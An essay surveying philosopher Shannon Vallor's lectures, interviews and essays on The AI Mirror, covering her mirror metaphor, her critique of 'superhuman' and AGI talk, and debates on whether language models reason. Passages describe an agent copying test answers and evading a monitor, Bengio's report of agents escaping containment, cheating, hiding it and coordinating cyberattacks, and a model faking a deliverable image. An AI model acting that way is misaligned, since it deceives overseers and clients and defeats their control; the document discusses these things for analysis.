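# Shannon Vallor's public talks, interviews and essays on The AI Mirror

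## Vallor, the book and the comparison of AI to a mirror

Shannon Vallor is a philosopher of technology who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh. Oxford University Press published her book *The AI Mirror* in 2024. In it she compares today's AI to a mirror, arguing that systems that learn from human data reflect the products of human thought without thinking. The comparison applies above all to large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which companies train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church's written interview *The Future’s Not Written* (2025), Vallor called even the most powerful current models "just mirrors made of math".

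Vallor argues that because AI has no mind, it is not about to rise up against anyone. For her, the danger comes from people who give up their own judgement to it and from the companies and governments that gain when they do. She also argues that because a model holds only patterns from past data, handing decisions to it carries those patterns into the future. *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror* (Lee, 2025) treats this point about time as the book's decisive argument.

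### Career and technomoral virtues

Vallor grew up in a working-class household near San Francisco. On the Edinburgh Futures Institute's podcast *Futures Conversations*, she recalled that nobody in her family had been to college and that she worked full time from the age of 17 until her doctorate. She was studying psychology when she took an evening course in ethics to meet a graduation requirement, and she changed subject within two weeks. Later, at Boston College, she came across an elective in the philosophy of technology, which few American departments then offered.

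Her first long-term academic post was at Santa Clara University in California, where she taught the philosophy of science. In 2006 she added a unit on the ethics of social media, and the students responded enthusiastically. According to Edinburgh Innovations' *Professor Shannon Vallor*, she then wrote a paper on social media and Aristotle's virtues for a conference at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, found a community of like-minded philosophers there, and dropped her previous research agenda.

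The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, then a senior scientist at Google Cloud, next invited Vallor to advise Google on how to apply the AI principles it had adopted in 2018. The work began at about a day a week and grew to half-time. Vallor told the Edinburgh Futures Institute that she had expected engineers to treat an ethicist as an intruder, but found that most people in the field wanted to build something good. That experience is relevant to her later talks, in which she criticizes the companies' incentives far more than the people who write the code. She also traces the book to those years, when she saw that the next wave of AI tools would raise new kinds of problems.

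Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Shannon Vallor*, her university staff page, dates her post at Google to 2018–2020 and her move to Edinburgh to 2020. There she co-directs the Centre for Technomoral Futures and BRAID, a research programme on responsible AI. The University of Edinburgh's *Shannon Vallor* describes BRAID as a six-year, £15.9 million effort to bring the arts and humanities into the field. She is also the 2026 recipient of the American Philosophical Association's Barwise Prize, according to the Green European Foundation's *Shaping AI, Shaping Ourselves*.

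The word "technomoral" goes back to Vallor's first book, *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), and to virtue ethics, which starts from character, whereas utilitarianism judges actions by their consequences and deontology by rules or principles. On The Good Robot, a podcast about feminism and technology, Vallor described virtues such as courage, honesty and compassion as moral skills that nobody is born with and that people build up by practice, at first by copying those who already have them. These skills have to adapt to their setting. A soldier in battle and a doctor who must perform a painful procedure on a child both need courage, but they will act very differently. Technomoral virtues are the traits people need to live well with new technology. Vallor gives special weight to practical wisdom, the ability to revise inherited moral habits when circumstances are new. Technology also changes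 character, for better or worse, because character grows out of what people do repeatedly and technology changes what they do. She is concerned about people who mistake a mirror for a mind because someone who leaves judgement to a machine gets no practice in judging.

### Glass, light and image

Vallor set out the comparison at length on 23 October 2024 in an inaugural lecture at the University of Edinburgh, "In a Mirror, Dimly: Why AI Can't Tell Our Stories, and Why We Must". She offered it to replace the metaphor of AI as a mind, which in her view the industry encourages because it sells products.

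Vallor compares AI to a glass mirror, in which a polished surface reflects light to produce an image. The surface is the learning algorithm, a set of software instructions that shapes a model, which is a large mathematical structure extracted from data. The light is data, and the reflected image is the output, whether text, sound or video. Light doesn't change ordinary glass, so to explain training she asked the audience to imagine glass that light alters, so that it reflects better the more light it receives. Data first arrives in bulk and polishes the surface, then arrives as the user's prompt once the surface is finished.

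To judge how well the mirror comparison fits, a reader needs to know roughly how a language model is trained. Developers start with a network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are initially random. A large model has billions of them. The developers feed in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, while a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. For every weight, the program works out which small change would lower the penalty, makes that change, and moves on to more text. Over trillions of tokens, the weights come to hold a great deal of information about grammar,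 facts, styles and forms of argument, because all of these help to predict text.

To answer a user, the program treats the prompt as the start of a text, draws one token from the predicted probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The "temperature" setting, which Vallor mentions in the lecture as a source of surprise, controls how likely the program is to draw less probable tokens. If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 2 changes them to 67 and 33 percent, and a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 94 and 6 percent.

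Companies turn a predictive model into a usable chatbot by training it further on sample conversations that people have written and on human ratings of its answers. They also train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics or programming problems that a computer can check.

The comparison fits the first stage of training well. The network gets its facts and opinions from the data, so a prejudice that runs through the data will tend to run through the answers. The comparison fits less well elsewhere. A glass mirror stores nothing and shows whatever is in front of it, whereas a chatbot's reply draws mostly on what other people wrote, which is why Vallor calls outputs "composite reflections". Training that rewards correct solutions is harder to fit into the comparison, because the model learns from its own attempts, and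 the successful attempt need not appear in any human text. Vallor's three parts include no obvious counterpart for this. In fairness, the method was new to the public in October 2024. OpenAI had released o1, an early reasoning model, only the month before, and interviewers were already asking her whether it could reason.

The three parts lead to the conclusion that matters most to Vallor, which she put to the audience as "A reflection of a mind is not a mind". Someone looking in the bathroom mirror knows there is no second person in the room. A reflected flower needs no water, and a reflected flame does not burn. She thinks AI companies want their customers to forget this.

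The flower and the flame make the point vivid, but they support it only if thinking is like the heat of the flame, which is lost in a reflection. A reflection loses warmth and depth but preserves some other things, such as the sentences on a printed page, which are reversed in a mirror but still legible. The dispute over machine reasoning depends on whether thinking is more like the heat or the words, and the metaphor cannot settle that.

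### The limits of the comparison

Vallor does not claim that the comparison fits all AI, which she described in the lecture as many technologies and also a field of scientific research. The mirror comparison best suits machine learning tools that learn from large volumes of human-generated data, with language models as the main example. It suits AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, rather poorly because AlphaFold learned from biological data. After the lecture, Vallor singled out AlphaFold as a use of AI that justified its cost.

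It is less clear how literally Vallor means the comparison. She said that no metaphor is perfect, but she also described a physicist at an earlier book talk who had concluded that language models functionally *are* mirrors, made of mathematics instead of glass. She then explained how this could be true. The comparison needs much less support if it is only an aid to understanding, because then it only has to mislead people less than comparing AI to a mind does.

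Speaking to the Edinburgh Futures Institute, Vallor called AI "a partial and distorted mirror" because the digitised writing used to train it comes disproportionately from men, the wealthy and the global north, and people then take the result to represent humanity.

Vallor says that AI, like a mirror, can reveal, magnify and distort. Models trained on narrow, high-quality medical data can reveal early signs of cancer or sepsis that doctors would otherwise miss. Her example of magnification is the pictures that the image generator Stable Diffusion returned for the prompt "CEO", none of which showed a woman. She counts these as a distortion too. Her clearest example of distortion is the claim, generated by Google's AI Overview tool, that nutritionists recommend eating one rock a day.

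She is grateful for such blunders because they dispel the illusion of a machine mind. Yet she also holds that there is no more thinking behind a model's correct answers than behind its wrong ones. The two remarks are in tension. If correct answers are no evidence of thought, it is not obvious why wrong ones should be evidence of its absence, and a case based on the blunders of 2024 would weaken as models improved. The stronger version of her argument rests on how the systems work, whatever their error rate.

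An audience member in Edinburgh pointed out that mirrors are flat and visual, while human beings take in the world through many senses, and asked what metaphor people should aim for instead. Vallor answered that models can reflect sound, text and code as well as images, and that this did not make them "something other than mirrors". The questioner then asked about models that combine all of these. Vallor said companies were already releasing such multimodal models, and conceded that this "puts a little bit of pressure on the mirror", because familiar mirrors work only for the eye. But she suggested that one could stretch the imagination slightly and think of a mirror "of a more complex construction". She did see a practical difference in that a multimodal model can convincingly fake how a person moves and sounds as well as how they look.

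Her reply is reasonable up to a point, because very little in the comparison depends on sight. Vallor needs the relation between recorded human output and what the model gives back, and that relation still holds when the recordings include speech and video. But the reply makes the metaphor looser, since a mirror that can reflect anything people record, in any combination, rules out less than an ordinary mirror would.

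### Appearances since May 2024

Vallor has made the case in many settings, but the public record is uneven, and the written pieces are the easiest to use. Vallor's *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), an essay in the magazine *Noema*, takes issue with the word "superhuman", a dispute that also involves the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror* (2024) is a feature based on an interview in the British Library, and Gordon and Vallor's *The AI Mirror* (2024) is a conversation published in *Nonprofit Quarterly*. Among the spoken appearances, the inaugural lecture and the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Futures Conversations* (2025) have full transcripts.

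Many others are available as recordings. These include a keynote for privacy and AI governance professionals, IAPP's *Challenging AI supremacy narrative and reinvigorating our sense of human agency* (2024), and a lecture back at Santa Clara, which the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Looking Into the AI Mirror with Professor Shannon Vallor* reports. Podcast descriptions need careful reading because they may not reflect Vallor's own words. An AI system generated the summary of the Human Risk podcast's *Professor Shannon Vallor on the AI Mirror* (2024), and the remark in Artificiality's *Shannon Vallor* (2024) that the mirror metaphor "reassures" is the hosts' opinion, not a quotation from her.

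The most recent talks are available mainly as titles and abstracts, which suggest a focus on how AI affects its users. PhilTech Talks' *The AI Mirror* announced a talk on chatbots, delusions and suicide. PhilEvents' *De-coding Our Humanity* advertised a Boston College lecture that would build on an earlier one at Darwin College, Cambridge. The Royal Opera House's *FRIDAY/SHIFT EXCHANGE* listed Vallor on the programme of an AI and opera festival, which Theatre News' *The Royal Opera launches RBO SHIFT* dates to June 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Faculty at NEH Summer Institute on Self Knowledge for Humans*, from the same month, lists self-knowledge and moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice, among her themes.

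| Date | Appearance | Kind | Transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2024 | Vallor in *Noema* | Essay | Full text |
| 4 June 2024 | IAPP conference | Keynote | None known; video |
| 16 August 2024 | Human Risk podcast | Podcast | None known; recording |
| 13 September 2024 | Artificiality | Podcast | None known; recording |
| 23 October 2024 | Inaugural lecture, University of Edinburgh | Lecture with questions | Yes |
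| 11 December 2024 | Nautilus | Feature based on an interview | Article text |
| Winter 2024 | Gordon and Vallor in *Nonprofit Quarterly* | Interview | Published text |
| 29 April, probably 2025 | Regan Lecture, Markkula Center for Applied Ethics | Lecture | None known; recording |
| 3 June 2025 (release) | *Futures Conversations*, Edinburgh Futures Institute | Podcast | Yes |
| 28 September 2025 | Gotto Lecture, Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church, New York | Lecture | None known; written interview beforehand |
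| 24 November 2025 | PhilTech Talks | Short talk | None known; abstract |
| 23 February 2026 | Boston College, in the PhilEvents listing | Lecture | None known; announcement |
| 25 April 2026 | Green European Foundation | Moderated conversation | None known; programme |
| 5 June 2026 | Royal Opera House, London | Festival talk | None known; programme |
| 14–26 June 2026 (whole institute) | Summer institute at Berkeley, in the University of Edinburgh listing | Invited lecturing | None known; listing |

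## The 2024 case against talk of superhuman AI and extinction

In her *Noema* essay of 23 May 2024, Vallor argues that calling AI "superhuman" does harm, whether the speaker is a salesman promoting it or a scientist who wants governments to rein it in. If a machine with no feelings or awareness counts as more than human, she reasons, then being human must amount to very little.

Her example of the scientist is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. In September 2023 both gave keynotes at a machine learning conference. Vallor spoke first and criticized talk of superhuman AI, and Bengio's keynote then featured such talk heavily. During questions she asked him how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster.

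Bengio interrupted Vallor to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a silicon machine couldn't perform the same computations as a brain. Vallor considers computational theories of the mind mistaken or incomplete but not absurd, and she writes that this part of his answer did not surprise her. She was shocked that he refused, at least at first, to grant that human intelligence includes far more than current AI tools can do. She concluded that they disagreed about human beings, not machine learning. Later in the session, Bengio asked to return to her question and seemed to be seeking common ground. Vallor remains unsure whether he really believes that people are only machines for completing tasks.

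By Vallor's own account, she asked about the products available in 2023, and Bengio replied about what machines could do in principle. Someone can consistently believe both that a silicon machine might one day do everything a brain does and that no current product comes close. Bengio's two questions are therefore weak evidence that he takes a reduced view of people.

They also agree on more than the exchange suggests. Vallor shares his concern about putting powerful but unreliable AI into critical infrastructure and defence systems, and she wants governments to control such systems better. She objects to the word "superhuman" because nobody needs it to make that case.

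### What "superhuman" means

Bengio's website defined superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor asks whether everything a person does counts as a task. Playing with a child and making a work of art are both intelligent behaviour, but she writes that anyone who treats either as a search for the most efficient solution is "doing it wrong".

She takes "superhuman" to mean "human, but more so". Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, only more intensely. His flight and strength don't make him superhuman, since rockets also fly and forklifts can move heavy things. Aeroplanes and cheetahs travel faster than any human runner, yet nobody calls them superhuman. If better performance were enough, superhuman computers would have existed since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus cracked codes faster than people could.

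Vallor anticipates the objection that Colossus beat people at one task, whereas Bengio is talking about a vast array of tasks. She answers that beating people at more tasks makes a machine superhuman only if a human being is nothing more than something that can do many tasks.

Ordinary usage is looser than this. Chess players call a computer's play superhuman and mean only that no person can match it. Vallor partly accepts the point, since she distinguishes superhuman speed or accuracy from *being* superhuman. Her remaining objection is to the unqualified phrase "superhuman AI", but Bengio had stated what he meant by it. His definition also describes machines, not people. A hospital can report that a program reads X-rays better than any radiologist without implying that reading X-rays is all a radiologist does.

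Vallor's argument is stronger when she considers what the word "superhuman" suggests. It implies a higher kind of being, and an audience may hear that implication and miss the definition. As evidence, she writes that when someone at a lecture or in an online forum points out that ChatGPT is only generating expected patterns of language, another person will often reply in all seriousness, "But so are we." This shows that some people hold the view she fears, but not that they got it from talk of superhuman AI. She notes herself that computational theories of the mind are as old as computer science.

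She traces the attitude further back, to employers in the Industrial Age who treated workers as inefficient machines and replaced them when their output fell. Labour and human rights movements resisted by insisting on standards such as dignity and justice. Vallor hopes for something similar now. Her optimism draws on the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who argued in 1984 that people often rediscover the value of an activity when technology has nearly displaced it. Cooking, for example, gained prestige after the microwave arrived. She suggests that the poverty of machine-made culture might likewise renew people's affection for making their own, while AI developers could turn to automating chores such as filing tax forms.

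### Two definitions of AGI

Vallor also accuses OpenAI of a "bait-and-switch" over artificial general intelligence (AGI), the company's goal. For decades, she writes, researchers used the term for a machine equivalent to a human mind. She quotes an IBM definition that still requires "a self-aware consciousness". OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

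Vallor told *Nautilus* that when she saw how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reframed the goal of AGI, she had to close her laptop and stare into space for half an hour. Under the new definition, an AGI could be "as mindless as a toaster" if it could do your job. In *Noema* she asks readers, "Are you no more than the work you completed today?" and complains that the definition leaves out whatever has no market price.

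The charge of narrowness is fair, although the charter defines a type of machine and makes no claim about what people are worth. The charge of a switch is weaker, because OpenAI published its charter in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, and so did not adopt the economic definition in response to finding its chatbots mindless. IBM's wording also describes "strong AI", a term philosophers use for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Researchers have long used "AGI" more loosely.

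Another of Vallor's statements depends heavily on which definition of AGI is used. In December 2024 she told Nautilus that the redefinition was a deliberate strategy to distract from the fact that "we haven't made AGI and we're nowhere near it". In context she probably meant AGI in the older sense. But in the *Nonprofit Quarterly* conversation, Gordon and Vallor (2024), she made the remark about conscious machines and about AGI in separate sentences, and added that a radical jump in computing capacity might change things. Her statement is therefore worth testing under both definitions.

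*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests the economic definition fairly directly. It uses 240 real projects in fields including architecture, product design, video production, game development and data analysis, most of them bought from freelancers who had already completed them for clients. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, meaning a model that works through a job on a computer by itself, receives the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds only if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

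*A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, reports that the best rate then rose to 15.8 percent in under eight months, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Part of the gain probably came from giving agents professional design and video software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticized drafts before submission. Most of the work still fell short of professional quality. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 even used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom that did not match its 3D model.

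The next large jump came with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). It scored 41.3 percent, against 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to the comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The best score had risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

Even 41.3 percent does not meet OpenAI's definition. It is less than half, and the index counts work that equals a professional's, whereas the charter requires machines to outperform people. Mazeika and colleagues also left out physical labour, projects that involve dealing with others, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Much paid work falls into those groups. The models' ability is also uneven within the index. The Center for AI Safety found that projects which took people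 longer were no harder for the models, but that the models still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music.

In December 2024, "nowhere near" was accurate by the economic definition, since even ten months later the best agents could complete almost none of these projects. But it was a poor guide to how long the gap would last. Two years after the interview, an AI agent could do about two in five of them to a professional standard.

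None of this settles the question under the older definition. The judges examine floor plans and videos, and even a perfect score wouldn't show whether the agent experienced anything while making them. Vallor could accept every figure above and still say that nobody has built a machine with a mind.

### Existential risk in another sense

Researchers usually use "existential risk" to mean human extinction or permanent collapse. In the second half of 2024, Vallor used the term for a different threat that she argued deserved attention. The description of In Conversation: OUP Podcast's *Shannon Vallor, "The AI Mirror"* (2024), released on 10 July, sets out the reasoning. Because language models mimic the output of a mind that understands, people are tempted to hand over thinking and reasoning to them, and those who do become less able to meet challenges or imagine a different future. The podcast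 was also due to cover her criticism of "doomers", who expect AI to destroy humanity, and of longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority.

On 20 November 2024, Vox published the interview *Shannon Vallor says AI does present an existential risk*, whose full headline adds that the risk is different from the one readers have in mind. Three weeks later, near the end of the Nautilus feature, Vallor called AI "a fairly imminent threat to the existential significance of human life".

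She takes this sense of "existential" from existentialism, the twentieth-century philosophy of human freedom and purpose. Humans, she told Gordon, are "animals plus freedom and responsibility". People can ask whether their society should be democratic or authoritarian and act on the answer, whereas a cow presumably never asks what kind of cow to be today. Lee traces the idea in her book to the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset and his notion of autofabrication, the task of making oneself.

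Vallor thinks AI threatens this freedom in two ways. People lose practice at thinking when machines do it for them, and they lose confidence when told that machines are wiser and more objective than they are. The second effect is political. In her metaphor, companies and governments already have their hands on the steering wheel, and they benefit when the passengers believe that AI is driving. She told Nautilus that authoritarians have long justified their rule by denying that people are fit to govern themselves, and that AI has revived this argument.

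Vallor's account is plausible, and parts of it are easy to recognize in advertising for AI. But in these interviews she supports it mainly with conversations she has had, which cannot show how many people have lost confidence in their judgement or whether AI was the cause. The redefinition was not new either. *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think*, a 2023 essay in Scientific American, had already described the danger as "more philosophical than apocalyptic".

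Using "existential" for two dangers can also cause confusion. Andrew Keen, who interviewed Vallor for his podcast *Keen On America*, wrote in his introduction that seeing AI as a mirror makes it "less of an existential threat to humanity". He and Vox, whose headline presents her as affirming an existential risk, are both right, but in different senses of the word.

Keen was openly sceptical. He called Vallor a "self-styled AI 'ethicist'" and joked that AI, like a reflection, is "both everything and nothing". The label is unfair to someone who holds a university chair in the subject and advised Google on it. The joke is partly fair, because a mirror that shows both society's flaws and its promise can fit almost any news about AI. It is a weaker objection to her claims about confidence and political power, whose truth doesn't depend on the metaphor.

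Vallor gives Nautilus a better reason to call the loss of confidence an existential risk, though almost in passing. She says that people will not deal with the climate emergency or the weakening of democracy unless they recover their trust in human judgement. On this view, the philosophical danger makes ordinary catastrophes more likely. She told Gordon that climate change is an existential risk in the usual sense, and that AI's demand for energy worsens it. But she did not estimate AI's share of emissions, which makes it hard to compare this danger with those she considers speculative.

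Vallor is harshest about people who welcome the end of human control. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and some look forward to machines that will replace humanity. She told Nautilus that such people take "a kind of religious comfort" in the belief that they are bringing our successors into existence. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of the trial-and-error training method called reinforcement learning, has expressed such views. He said in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans", and had earlier said that "we should not resist succession".

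Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has also said that humanity may be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence, but unlike Sutton, he means it as a warning. Vallor's criticism of people who take comfort in replacement does not apply to those trying to prevent it. It also does not apply to the many transhumanists who want longer, healthier human lives and no machine successors.

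### Loss of control without a mind

Vallor's main argument against warnings of extinction in 2024 was about the motives of the people giving them. She told Gordon that the people who profit most from AI push these stories hardest. In her view, the stories draw governments' attention away from present harms and flatter the people who tell them, since whoever builds the machine that saves or destroys humanity becomes the most important person in history. She compared a government that regulates future AGI and neglects today's AI to a homeowner who installs a burglar alarm while the roof is on fire.

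Suspicion of self-interest is reasonable when a company asks for rules that suit it, but it fits Bengio poorly. He is a professor who founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build trustworthy AI with money from the Canadian and German governments. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Even a self-interested warning can be correct, so the technical argument still needs an answer.

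Part of Vallor's answer is that AI tools have no awareness or desires, and so have "no need to come after us for anything". But a chess program will take an opponent's queen without any desire to win. Arguments about loss of control require only a system that selects actions because they lead to some result. For example, an agent trained to get high scores on programming tests can raise its score by copying the answers if it can reach the file that contains them. If a monitor would stop the copying, evading the monitor will also raise the score. Training that rewards high scores can strengthen both habits even if the agent feels nothing.

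Vallor conceded this in the same answer to Gordon, saying that more powerful machines "could still do a lot of damage even if they remain mindless". Her case against machine minds therefore gives no reassurance about how machines will behave. The remaining disagreement is about how soon the danger might arrive and how much attention it deserves. She thought that many of the extinction scenarios were 50 or 100 years away, if they ever came. She reported in *Noema* that Bengio was warning of a loss of control within a few years.

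By September 2026, Bengio was pointing to recent cybersecurity incidents, which he wrote in *AI Is at a Turning Point* (2026), an essay for *TIME*, had provided "a real-world preview of what it looks like to lose control of AI". Two days later, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* on his blog, he described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had set, including cyberattacks. He treats these as cases of misalignment, meaning AI that behaves in ways its developers did not intend. In an AFP report published by The Korea Times as *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he called for guardrails comparable to nuclear arms controls. He was no less worried in November, judging by CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

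These incidents fall far short of extinction, which would require much more capable systems that people failed to stop. But they show that AI with no demonstrated inner life can act against its developers' wishes and try to hide it. They happened less than two years after Vallor said the worst scenarios were decades away.

Philip Ball, who wrote the Nautilus feature, now also makes her argument about motive. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), he argues that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction on everyone else. He was responding to the alarm after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned. Coxon's former colleague Evan Hubinger had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 percent, and Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable". Ball replies that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities.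 That may explain why the public listens to some experts and ignores others, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether 10 percent is too high.

Vallor has made no known public reply to Bengio's newer case. She could accept most of it without changing her view of minds, and it supports her remark in *Noema* that warnings about dangerous AI do not depend on the word "superhuman". But her estimate of 50 or 100 years would be much harder to keep.

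## Interviewers' questions about whether AI can reason, from September 2024

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, the Vox reporter Sigal Samuel asked Vallor whether it could really reason. Vallor replied, "It's a kind of meta-mimicry." Her answer was published five months later in Samuel's *Is AI really thinking and reasoning — or just pretending to?* (2025), which the University of Edinburgh's *Media contributions* dates to 21 February. By then OpenAI had announced a stronger successor, o3, so her comments on o1 appeared beside other people's opinions of newer models.

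Vallor used the term "meta-mimicry" to mean that o1 imitates how people arrive at statements, as well as the statements themselves, which ChatGPT had already imitated. The training data contain many examples of this process, such as doctors working from symptoms to a diagnosis and judges weighing evidence. She added that OpenAI had not dramatically changed the architecture, so she saw no reason to think that o1 was doing something new and magical.

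The point about architecture is a sound warning against magical thinking, but it leaves the question of whether AI can reason largely open, because the same network can do very different things after different training. The idea of meta-mimicry raises a harder question, because imitating a process can be one way of carrying it out, at least when the process consists of manipulating symbols. Someone who imitates a person eating gets no food, but a child who correctly copies the steps of long division gets the right quotient and has done long division, though the child may not understand why the steps work.

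### The man, the boat and the goat

Vallor's other evidence was that o1, like ChatGPT before it, failed at some very easy questions. The best-known example comes from a centuries-old puzzle in which a farmer must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that holds only the farmer and one of them. The wolf will eat the goat, or the goat will eat the cabbage, if the farmer leaves them alone together. The farmer can get everything across in seven crossings by taking the goat over, returning, taking the wolf over, bringing the goat back, taking the cabbage over, returning, and taking the goat over again.

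Sceptics gave ChatGPT a version with only a man, a boat and a goat. The man and the goat can simply cross together, but ChatGPT gave an absurd answer that included a cabbage, which wasn't in the prompt. Vallor told Samuel that such failures were "compelling evidence that it's not reasoning at all".

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, gave a different explanation in the same article. He thinks the model recognized a famous puzzle and applied the solution that had worked in training. He said the model often answers correctly if the user warns it that the question is a trick. People make the same kind of mistake. A student who has just spent a month on colour theory may be asked why a painter made the sky blue and write about the divine heavens, when the answer is that the sky is blue.

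The warning's effect is the best part of Greenblatt's reply. A warning shows that the usual answer is wrong but does not give the right one, so the model must be able to do more than recite. Still, few people would add a cabbage to the story, and Greenblatt himself said that models rely more on memory than people do and generalize less well.

More systematic tests support that concession. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a school arithmetic problem about picking kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were smaller than average. The small kiwis still count, but every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered this way than on the originals. This pattern is better evidence for Vallor than a single silly answer. It shows that the models of that period reasoned unreliably and that some of their success came from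 familiarity with the problems. The claim that they were "not reasoning at all" is much stronger, and anyone making it would also have to explain how the models solved unfamiliar problems.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agreed that the models were doing some meta-mimicry but objected to the claim that they were *just* doing that. In a physics class, she said, one student copies answers from the back of the book, another understands physics so deeply that she can derive any equation she needs, and most have memorized 25 equations and try to work out which one applies. She compared an AI model to a not very bright but extremely diligent student who has memorized 500 equations and combines a lot of memory with a little reasoning.

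Cotra suspected that people who say "just" want to imply that AI will have little effect on the world. That suspicion doesn't apply to Vallor, who thinks mindless machines can do great damage. The physics class is a more serious problem for her claim of "not at all", because it makes reasoning a matter of degree.

### Experience, concepts and unfamiliar minds

Between October and December 2024, Vallor gave fuller reasons for her view, arguing that language models have no experience, invent their explanations afterwards, and can only rearrange the past. Performance measures cannot show whether a model has experience, but experiments can examine its explanations, and new discoveries are relevant to whether it can only rearrange the past.

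In the Nautilus interview of December 2024, Philip Ball agreed with Vallor that apocalyptic claims had received too much attention, but he pressed her on whether AI could have a mind. He cited o1's intermediate steps and pointed out that AI has memory and can learn. He also mentioned a proposal by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the complexity theorist David Krakauer that these systems might be minds of an unfamiliar kind. Vallor said she was "quite skeptical" that this described current systems, though she was not opposed in principle to the idea that people might one day build machine minds.

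Vallor explained that she sees thinking as a particular set of experiences, and that thinking without experience is "like water without the hydrogen". This puts her at odds with Alan Turing, who in 1950 replaced the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether their answers could pass for a person's. She considers a machine that passes this test only an imitator. Rapaport (2026), a defence of Turing, argues that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a language model to be intelligent. Vallor could agree that people's perception matters a great deal, since she worries about how readily they take a model for a mind.

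Chemists discovered that water contains hydrogen, but the comparison with water assumes that thinking must contain experience, which is the point in dispute. In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, Masley (2026) uses the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it feels like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly depend on neither, and that where they do need consciousness, they need only access consciousness, which a machine could have without feeling anything.

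Some thinking seems to happen outside awareness. A person may give up on a crossword clue and then think of the answer an hour later. Vallor could reply that this happened in a conscious being, for whom the answer means something. But if she defines thinking to include experience, no proof or program could count against her claim that AI does not think, and the claim implies nothing about which problems AI can solve.

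In a December 2025 blog post, Mark Bernstein, a reader, wrote that he had held roughly Vallor's view in 2024 but no longer found it supportable without vitalism, the belief that living things contain some special ingredient. The criticism is unfair to Vallor, who allows that machines could have minds, but it does raise the question of what a machine would need to have one.

As part of her answer, Vallor told Nautilus that what researchers call concepts in a language model are really "a statistical mapping of associations" in a mathematical space with many dimensions. She said the mapping finds solutions more efficiently than random search, but that people don't think that way. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, tested how much such a mapping can do by replacing most or all of the content words in a text with nonsense. Models could still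 recover the meaning, turning "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The made-up words carry no associations of their own, so the models must use the structure around them. This shows that calling something a statistical mapping is a poor guide to its limits, though it doesn't show that the models have concepts in Vallor's sense.

Ball also asked about machines that write convincing prose and make music that some listeners take for human work. Vallor answered that "a mirror image can dance", meaning that AI can perform without the inner experience. She said that with AI art there is "nothing on the other side participating in this communication". That is a good reason to value a friend's song differently from a generated one, though it does not mean the generated song must sound worse.

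Vallor most sharply criticized Geoffrey Hinton, who had told a conference in 2024 that people understand language "in much the same way" as language models do. She said he was "so far out over his skis". In her view, brains and machine learning models resemble each other only superficially, and there is every reason to think that the large physical differences between them matter. But an abacus and a pocket calculator also differ physically, and both can add. The physical differences matter to Hinton's claim only if understanding language depends on something that brains have and models lack, and the only such thing she named in the interview was experience.

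Vallor was more persuasive about feelings. Hinton had suggested that a language model can have them, and she objected that he could say so only by reducing emotion to a pattern of behaviour, with nothing felt. A machine could fit that definition without having what people ordinarily mean by fear or joy. Hinton's defenders could similarly object that Vallor builds experience into her definition of thinking.

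### Explanations invented afterwards

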